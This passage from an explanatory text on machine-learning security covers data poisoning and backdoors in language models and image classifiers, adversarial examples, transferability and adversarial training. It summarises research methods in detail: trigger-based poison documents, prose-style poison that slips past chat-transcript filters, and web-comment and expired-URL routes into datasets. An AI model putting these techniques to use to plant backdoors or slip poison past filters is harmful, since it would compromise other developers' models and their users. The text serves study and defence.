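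Researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

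Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They tested each model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the outputs. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly incoherent.

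The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with an increase above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model, the attack was not noticeably weaker.

Clean text does not dilute the poison as clean readings do in the factory. Each clean reading pulls A's mean back towards 2, but clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it does little to undo what the model learned about the trigger from the poison. For example, suppose the spam filter has a third input, x₃, which is 1 if a message contains a certain nonsense word and 0 otherwise. The slope of the loss for the new weight, w₃, is (p − y)x₃, so messages without the word do not change w₃, however many the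 company trains on. Now suppose a spam message scores 3 without the word, and the fraudster submits copies that contain the word and are labelled "legitimate". With the step size used earlier and the other weights held fixed, each copy lowers w₃ by up to 0.1. After about 40 copies, adding the word is enough to get the message through.

In a deep network, no parameter serves only the trigger, so training on clean text can still disturb the backdoor. But this interference seems weak when clean and poisoned examples are mixed together. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) of existing models. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones they needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and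 a trigger for switching to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. Each experiment kept the model the same while changing the amount of clean data, so any tendency of larger models to learn from fewer examples can't explain these results.

The required number depends on the training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the size of each training step to a sixteenth. In the spam filter, too, smaller steps mean that it takes more copies to move w₃ the same distance.

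The main result concerns a very simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. A model can do this without understanding anything about the user's request, and the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of leaking data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

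A backdoor can also fade with further training. In a second test, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added poison that made it switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued with clean text only, and the success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they could not explain why. When they then trained the model to answer German questions in English, the success rate dropped almost to zero. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

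### Harder backdoors need more poison

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with models above 13 billion parameters. In the closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder backdoor in smaller models. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was meant to make the models run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. The table shows their results with small amounts of poison and a trigger made of rare characters.

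| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts where the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |

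In a 4-billion-parameter model, 250 documents also had no effect with a different trigger that was otherwise much more effective. These results suggest that 250 documents are not enough to create some kinds of backdoor. They don't refute Souly and colleagues, who tested an easier behaviour and measured it before any further clean training.

It remains unclear whether the number of documents or their share matters more for harder behaviours. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with twenty times as much poison. Hu and colleagues attribute this to chance, which is plausible because three otherwise identical runs at that size with 0.1% poison had success rates from 3.8% to 20%.

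The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was written. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix. In a model with 4 billion parameters, with 0.1% poison and file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, the imitation conversations succeeded on 3.2% of prompts and the prose on 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the prose teaches the model something like a fact, which it can apply in new settings, while the conversations teach a habit that later training overwrites. A filter that looks for chat transcripts would miss the prose.

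Larger models may also need less poison. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, all three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, and the attack's success rate rose with size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. Five poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96% on a model with 7 billion parameters and 25% on one with 1.5 billion, although the lower figure comes from a single run.

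### Getting poison into the dataset

The researchers in these experiments put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it past web crawlers and filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for text posted in the comment sections of websites. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. They then simulated an attack by replacing real comments with their own text. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages concerned passed the filters for format, language and quality. The probability that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

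0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting.

This estimate combines results about different kinds of documents. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words and sat inside longer pages of ordinary text, whereas the poisoned documents in Souly's experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish attacks but leaves about two thirds of planted false claims intact. Comment sections are therefore a more plausible route for misinformation than for the backdoor that needed only 250 documents.

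Graf and colleagues also tested misinformation, using questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the same company in 63.7% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the difference.

Attackers can also alter image datasets. Some of these datasets consist of web addresses instead of the images themselves, so an attacker who buys an expired address can decide which picture future developers will download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that many developers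 train on the same datasets, so one successful alteration can affect all of their systems.

### Medical answers and security alerts

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false information about some medical subjects in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and left other subjects unaltered as controls. According to a summary of the study by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, even a small amount of misinformation in the training data can produce a model whose answers could endanger patients. The attack needs no trigger, because a patient only has to ask about an affected subject.

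Unlike nonsense triggers, medical subjects also appear in true statements in the clean data. According to the paper's supplement, subjects such as depression and strokes are among the most frequent in The Pile, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. False claims about a rarely mentioned medicine would probably do more damage than the same number about strokes, because the data contain fewer true statements to offset them.

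The study simulated an attack and did not follow real patients. A doctor might also reject the model's false answer. Alber and colleagues also propose an automatic check that compares the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. The check can catch a false answer even when nobody has found the false documents behind it.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a setting in which a person is less likely to intervene. A hypothetical security team receives thousands of alerts about suspicious activity and uses a language model to discard the harmless ones. The researchers fine-tuned two models on invented alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, after setting some aside for testing. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user named Alice, all labeled "benign". The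 table shows each model's accuracy and the share of Alice's malicious alerts that it wrongly dismissed.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: Alice's alerts dismissed | Qwen3 4B: accuracy | Qwen3 4B: Alice's alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean alerts only | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Clean and poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

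Suppose a program that steals passwords runs on Alice's computer and sets off an alert. The poisoned model labels the alert benign, the team's software discards it, and no analyst sees it. The team might have chosen this model for its benchmark score of 82.7%, far above the original model's 18%. Karlsen and Eilertsen describe this chain of events but did not connect their models to a working alert system.

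The reported figures don't establish that the result is a "perfect backdoor", as the paper calls it. Of the original alerts, 85% were benign, so a program that dismissed every alert would be right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than the poisoned models were. The paper doesn't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models dismissed, so readers can't tell whether the models had learned to dismiss Alice's alerts specifically or nearly all alerts. The clean version of Qwen already dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts, so the poison can account for at most the remaining 29 percentage points, compared with 80 for Llama.

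### Damage without an attacker

Training data often contain accidental errors. Engineers call mistakes in the labels *label noise*, and the effects of random mistakes partly cancel out. If a clerk at the factory swapped the labels of five typical healthy pumps and five typical failing ones, A's mean would rise to 2.3, B's would fall to 7.7, and the boundary would stay at 5. An attacker avoids this cancellation by choosing errors that all move the boundary in the same direction.

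Accidents can also push the boundary in one direction. If a loose sensor recorded 42 on five healthy pumps, the boundary would move to 6, as it did in the attack. Unlike a loose sensor, a saboteur knows about the gap between 5 and 6, can exploit it, and will switch to less obvious values if the factory starts rejecting readings of 42.

Sambasivan and colleagues (2021), in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, use the term *data cascades* for data problems that compound and cause harm downstream. In the factory, a technician might fit the sensor badly, a clerk might file its readings without question, and an engineer might train the classifier on them. Months later, pumps would start to break down without warning, and few people would suspect the sensor. Poisoned data can also set off a cascade, but the concept is about how a problem grows from one stage of work to the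 next, whoever caused it.

*Model collapse* can happen when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose an engineer fits a bell curve to ten healthy readings, draws ten artificial readings from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and keeps repeating this. On average, the variance of ten readings around their own mean is nine tenths of the variance of the curve that produced them. After ten rounds, the expected variance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original. Unusual but healthy readings become rarer each round, and a model trained on the final set might mistake a real one for a sign of failure. This happens without anyone inserting a false value, because every artificial reading is a fair sample from the previous curve. With 1,000 readings per round, the expected variance falls by only 0.1% each time, and if the engineer keeps the original readings in the mix, the variance cannot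 shrink to zero.

Collapse and poisoning can occur together. Developers who collect text from the web also collect text written by other models, so a poisoned model's answers can end up in the next model's training data without further effort by the attacker.

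## How small input changes grow inside a network

A fraudster who can't alter a spam filter's training data can still alter the message. The filter trained on correct labels had w₁ = 0.8 for each link and b = −1, so it gave a stranger's invoice with four links a score of 2.2 and blocked it. If the fraudster removes three of the links, the score becomes 0.8 × 1 − 1 = −0.2 and the invoice gets through. Removing links changes only the input, whereas poisoning gave the original four-link message the same score by changing the model, which stays damaged until someone retrains it.

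An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered during use so that a trained model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled correctly, and looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong label. If x is the image, r the change, f the classifier and l the wrong label, they wanted

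the r with the smallest length ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) = l

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Finding the exact answer is too hard, so they approximated it by following the slope of the loss. Training uses slopes to adjust the parameters, whereas this search uses them to adjust the pixels.

They found such a change for every image they tried. In one set of examples, people could hardly see any difference, but AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random changes do far less harm. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of about 1 per pixel made the digits hard for people to read, but 51% of the answers were correct.

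### What depth can add

A deep network passes its input through many layers, so a change that grows a little at each one could be large by the end. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function limits this growth. It is the smallest number L such that, for every input x and every change r,

‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

A function that triples its input has a Lipschitz constant of 3. If the first network layer has constant L₁, the change that leaves it is at most L₁‖r‖. This is the change that enters the second layer, so the change that leaves the second layer is at most L₂L₁‖r‖. Szegedy and his co-authors continued in this way through all K layers:

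change in output ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K × ‖r‖

Ten layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 2, can multiply the size of an input change by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a change of length 0.01 could change the output by up to 10.24. Ten layers, each with a constant of 0.5, would shrink every change to about a thousandth of its size or less. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth.

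A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then replaces negative results with zero. The second step never enlarges a change, so the layer can enlarge it by no more than the matrix can. For AlexNet's eight layers of this kind, Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits between 2.75 and 11 on how many times each layer can enlarge a change. Multiplying these gives a limit of about 793,000 for the eight layers combined.

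That product is a ceiling and doesn't predict what a real change will do. To reach it, the change would have to point in the most sensitive direction at every layer, and the direction that one layer stretches most may be one to which the next layer hardly responds. Replacing negative numbers with zero can also remove part of a change, much as an ordinary program can cancel an error before it reaches the output. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) illustrates the gap with the absolute value of a number, which a small network can compute as

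|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The absolute value never changes by more than x does, so its true constant is 1. The layer-by-layer bound is 2 because it allows for both terms changing in full at the same time, even though one of them is always zero. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) also found in experiments on larger networks that the product of the layers' constants was significantly higher than the actual constant.

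A large bound is therefore weak evidence that a network is easy to fool, but a small bound guarantees that small input changes have only small effects on the output. Suppose a classifier chooses its label by whether a score is above zero, and an input scores 2.2. If the bound is L, changing the label requires an input change of length at least 2.2/L. When L is 1,024, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only for changes shorter than about 0.002, but when L is 2, the guarantee covers all changes shorter than 1.1. Developers can try to keep every layer's constant low during training, but this limits what the network can compute. For example, a network with a layer-by-layer bound of 1 could not compute |x|.

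### Many tiny changes at once

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples don't require depth at all. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε should add ε wherever the weight is negative and subtract it wherever the weight is positive, if the aim is to lower the score. Every input then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

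ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With weights averaging 0.02 and changes of 0.01, a model with 100 inputs shifts by 0.01 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.02. A model with 10,000 inputs, enough for a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, shifts by 2. If its score was 1, the probability of the original label falls from 0.73 to 0.27, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range.

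This also explains why random noise is much less effective. If each of the 10,000 changes has a random sign, most of them cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of n. Here the total is about 0.01 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves by choosing the signs.

The linear explanation is compatible with the Lipschitz bound. If all 10,000 weights have magnitude 0.02, the model's Lipschitz constant is √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2. The attacker's change of 0.01 per pixel has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so the shift of 2 is the largest the bound allows. A change that is tiny in every pixel can still be long when measured over the whole picture, before any layer amplifies it.

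For deep networks, Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, then changed every pixel's value by ε in the direction that raised the loss, in a single step without a search. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a deep network 89.4%. But the deep network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the linear classifier.

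The explanation is less secure for deep networks than for linear models. A network that replaces negative numbers with zero divides its possible inputs into many regions, and is exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, and tends to cross more than a path in a random direction does. The network is therefore not linear along that path, although the explanation assumed it was. The arithmetic still holds for linear models and the one-step attack still works, but other features of deep networks may contribute to their errors.

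### Whether deep learning is the cause

If depth were the main cause, deep networks should need much smaller changes than linear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average change per pixel that they needed to make each of several classifiers wrong on every MNIST training image:

| Classifier | Errors on ordinary test images | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.4% | 0.062 |
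| Linear, trained with a strong penalty on large weights | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The ordinary linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the deeper networks. The one with small weights was harder to fool, as the linear explanation predicts, but it also made far more mistakes on unaltered digits.

Attacks on other kinds of model are just as old. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting certain keywords. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with as wide a gap as possible, almost always missed the malicious file. The best attack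 was to keep adding the keyword that counted most strongly towards "legitimate", up to a limit, and then move on to the next.

Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much harder to evade. Their scores were nearly flat over large areas, so the slope gave the attacker no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues changed the search to also make the file resemble legitimate ones, the attack succeeded far more often. The networks had looked robust partly because the first attack was poor at finding their weaknesses.

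Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison to decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by looking up the most similar training examples. Images they altered to fool a logistic regression also fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. Their deep network was the least affected by images made for other types of model, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. This ranking is rough because the changes they made for the decision tree were much smaller than those for the other models. But the experiment does not support the idea that deep learning is unusually weak.

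Depth can even help in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with enough hidden units can give different outputs for different training examples while keeping its output constant around each one, which a linear model cannot do. Ordinary training doesn't reward this behavior.

There is still a reason to associate the weakness with deep learning, which made it practical to build products that use raw, high-dimensional inputs, where attackers can make small changes in many more places. The spam filter has only two inputs, and the fraudster had to remove three links to get past it, which someone might notice. An image classifier receives tens of thousands of pixel values, and an attacker can change all of them slightly. A linear model that received the same pixels would be exposed too, but few people would use one on raw images.

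### Features that predict well but break easily

Deep networks also learn their own features, and some of these may be fragile. Suppose a network can use two features to tell cats from dogs. Ear shape has a value of about +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and is right 90% of the time. A faint texture has a value of about +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, but is right 99% of the time. Training for accuracy will favour the texture. An attacker who can shift both values by 0.02 can then give a cat the texture value of a dog while hardly changing its ear-shape value.

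Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made this idea precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over inputs x is above zero, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every x. In the example, the texture's average falls from 0.01 to −0.01 under attack, so the texture is useful but not robustly useful. The ears' average falls only from 1 to 0.98, so they are robustly useful.

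To find out whether real datasets contain such features, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to the wrong class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture that people would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers only on these pictures and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new classifiers were right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The altered pictures must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that help to identify cats in ordinary pictures.

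Some of that accuracy could have come from robust features that the alterations had slightly strengthened. To control for this, the researchers also assigned the wrong classes by a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every dog was labeled a cat. A classifier that relied on visible features would then have learned to match them with the wrong classes and done badly on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

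It is less clear how much fragile features explain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on these features in other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. In the worst of four training methods, CIFAR-10 pictures with only fragile features gave about 31% of the accuracy that the same method reached with normal pictures, compared with 79% for pictures with only robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that suit supervised learning, and compare them to the meaningless pattern that triggers a backdoor.

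Data can't be the only source of the weakness either. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites several proofs that adversarial examples exist even in untrained networks with random weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, and their experiment shows only that fragile features are one cause.

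### Why one attack works on many models

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another model trained separately. Researchers call this *transferability*. It can occur even when neither model is derived from the other, unlike a weakness that persists through fine-tuning.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether changes that fool one network also fool another trained on different data. They divided MNIST into two halves with no images in common and trained networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on one half fooled those trained on the other only 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the target's exact boundary can therefore compensate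 by pushing inputs further past the boundary of a similar model.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this happens because models trained for the same task learn similar things. If two models have similar weights, a change that lines up with one set of weights will roughly line up with the other. When their deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared fragile features. They trained five network designs on the apparently mislabelled pictures described above, made with a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Both explanations imply that "adversarial bugs" should transfer poorly, because they depend on the details of one model's weights.

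Transfer lets an attacker target a model without seeing its parameters. Papernot and his co-authors sent 800 inputs to a classifier hosted by Amazon and recorded the labels it returned. They trained a logistic regression on those labels, made adversarial examples for this substitute, and sent them to Amazon's classifier, which misclassified 96.19% of them. When they used the same method on a classifier hosted by Google, it misclassified 88.94%. These results are from 2016 and cover simple tasks, so they don't show how current commercial models would perform.

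A larger system's safeguards may fail together. Suppose a company checks every file with two detectors that each miss 10% of malicious files, independently of each other. Only 1% of malicious files get past both. But if an attacker makes files that always fool the first detector, and 87% of them also fool the second, then 87% get past both. Using several types of model helps somewhat. When Papernot and colleagues had five types vote on each digit, images made to fool logistic regression fooled the vote 44.14% of the time. Differences in training may help too, because Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between models trained with the different methods they tested.

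### Training against attacks

The most widely studied defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own model throughout training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. The aim is to find

the θ that minimises the average over all examples of [the largest L(θ; x + δ, y) for any allowed change δ]

Like data poisoning, adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another, but here the developer chooses the parameters first and the simulated attacker responds. It takes a lot of computation because every training step requires a new round of attacks. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version, the error rate on digits altered by the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that test didn't include stronger attacks.

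Researchers now compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its main test allows an attacker to change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 steps out of 255, and uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to search for the most damaging change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 robust models from the leaderboard, published up to 2024. The most robust of these on the main test correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked pictures and 93.6% of ordinary ones. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary pictures, so the robust model makes about 64 mistakes per 1,000 ordinary pictures, compared with 5.

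Training for robustness lowers ordinary accuracy more on harder tasks. The table compares the ordinary accuracy of the ten most robust models on each dataset with that of the best model that had no such training. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Ten most robust models: average accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model | Gap in percentage points |
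|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.65% | 99.50% | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 74.87% | 96.08% | 21.21 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 77.94% | 91.00% | 13.06 |

Adversarial training causes only part of the gap, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the 98 robust models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 12.0 points. Bunzel could compare 96 of them with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, and the average gap for those was 7.6 points.

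Fragile features would explain why robust models still lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures, since a model that stops using these features gives up helpful information. But this loss may be avoidable on some tasks. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset where a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust.

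*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure than the leaderboard's, 76.63% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, without any adversarial training. Its model is partly random, so the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 runs to estimate which way to change the picture. The two percentages therefore come from different tests, and the developers measured the higher one themselves. Biggio's neural networks also looked robust until the researchers improved their search, so the new defence needs testing by people who design attacks specifically for it.

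## What a model inherits from the model it was made from

Instead of training a large model from scratch, most developers start with a foundation model, which another organisation has trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. They may fine-tune it, train a smaller model on its answers (distillation) or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Adversarial examples can transfer even between models that have only their task in common. A fine-tuned model has far more in common with its source, because it starts with all of the source's parameters, including any that cause errors.

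### Why fine-tuning leaves old faults in place

Suppose a second company copies the poisoned spam filter and fine-tunes it on its own correctly labelled mail. The copy has two defects because the fraudster lowered the weight on links, w₁, from 0.8 to 0.2 and the weight on a nonsense word, w₃, to −4. The other settings are still w₂ = −3 and b = −1.

A stranger's spam message with four links scores −0.2, a spam probability of 0.45. The slope of the loss for w₁ is (0.45 − 1) × 4 = −2.2, so one training step of a tenth of that size on this single message raises w₁ to 0.42 and largely repairs it. The step also raises b slightly, so the message now scores about 0.7 and the filter blocks it.

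Only messages that contain the nonsense word can change w₃, and the company's own mail never contains it, so w₃ stays at −4 however long the fine-tuning lasts. Even after w₁ returns to 0.8, adding the word to a four-link message lowers its score from 2.2 to −1.8 and gets it past the filter. A penalty on large weights, like the one in AlphaZero's loss, would shrink w₃ slightly at every step, but a short fine-tuning run would leave most of it.

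*Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar explanation for image networks. A fine-tuning dataset is usually small, so training on it hardly changes the weights that are irrelevant to the new task. In the paper's example, a developer takes a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object, 59 of them birds, and fine-tunes it to distinguish 200 kinds of bird. The weights that matter only for the other 941 kinds stay in the network, along with any defects that depend on them.

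If irrelevant weights carry the defects, removing them before fine-tuning should reduce inheritance. The researchers built a tool that multiplies every weight by either 0 or 1 and searches for the combination that minimises

loss on the new task + share of weights kept

They then measured how often adversarial examples still fooled the fine-tuned network. Averaged across two network designs and five datasets, the rate was 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 16% when the tool had first removed about half of the weights. Accuracy on the new tasks fell by only about one percentage point.

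The rate of inheritance isn't fixed. For one of the two designs, adding dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) cut the rate after ordinary fine-tuning from 79% to 44%. A low rate doesn't prove that a network is robust. Removing weights may only have made the old attacks obsolete, and an attacker who designs new ones for the smaller network might do better.

### Whether "catastrophic inheritance" adds anything

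Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, proposed a name for harm that flaws in pre-training data cause after someone has adapted the model. They define it as

CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

An algorithm A_up trains the foundation model M on data D_up, producing the model f. A developer adapts it using data D_down and an algorithm A_down, and g is the harm that follows.

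The formula correctly makes the harm depend on both stages of training. In the spam example, the outcome depended on whether the second company's mail contained the nonsense word. But the paper leaves g unspecified, so a developer can't use the definition to predict whether a particular flaw will survive. The definition also doesn't cover all of the paper's own examples. In one, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, so the adaptation itself causes the damage. In another, GPT-3.5 was less accurate on medical questions in languages other than English, a flaw that occurs without any adaptation.

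In their table of examples, Chen and colleagues also write that fine-tuned models inherit at least 50% of poisoning, adversarial and backdoor vulnerabilities, but in their text they give a probability of about 50% that a model inherits such vulnerabilities. Readers should treat the figure with care, because the first is a minimum share and the second is an approximate probability. Qi's results show how much either could vary with the training method. The term works as a label for a research programme, but "dependency" already describes the relation, and it is more useful to ask what the later training data contain.

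### Backdoors after retraining

*BadNets* (2017) was an early test of whether a backdoor survives reuse. The researchers trained a network on pictures of US traffic signs so that it mislabelled any sign with a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note. They then adapted the network to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might after downloading it. They kept the early layers, which turn a picture into features, and retrained the last three from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The table compares the results with those of networks that nobody had tampered with.

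| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| US signs, honest | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| US signs, backdoored | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish signs, made from the honest network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish signs, made from the backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The backdoor survived but became much weaker. The square lowered accuracy by 85 percentage points in the US network and by 13 in the Swedish one. In the last layer that the user kept, the researchers found groups of neurons that became active only when the square was present, and these still responded to it in the Swedish network. The backdoor probably weakened because the user replaced the layers that connected those neurons to a wrong label.

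The square still did some harm because clean Swedish pictures don't activate those neurons, so training had almost no slope for correcting the new weights attached to them. Those weights probably stayed close to their random starting values, so the square added something like noise to the decision. The researchers could make this worse by multiplying the neurons' input weights by 20 before the user downloaded the network. Accuracy with the square then fell to 45.1%. Clean accuracy also dropped, to 68.3%, which might have made the user suspicious.

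Chatbot developers usually train a language model on raw text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned training data survive post-training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. For post-training, they fine-tuned the models on example conversations and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

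Three of their four attacks survived. The first, a gibberish backdoor like the one in Souly's experiment, worked on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models answered as coherently as clean ones. The second used a trigger to make a model repeat its prompt, which might contain private information. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more this way than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The third had no trigger and biased models toward one product over another or toward falsehoods, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas.

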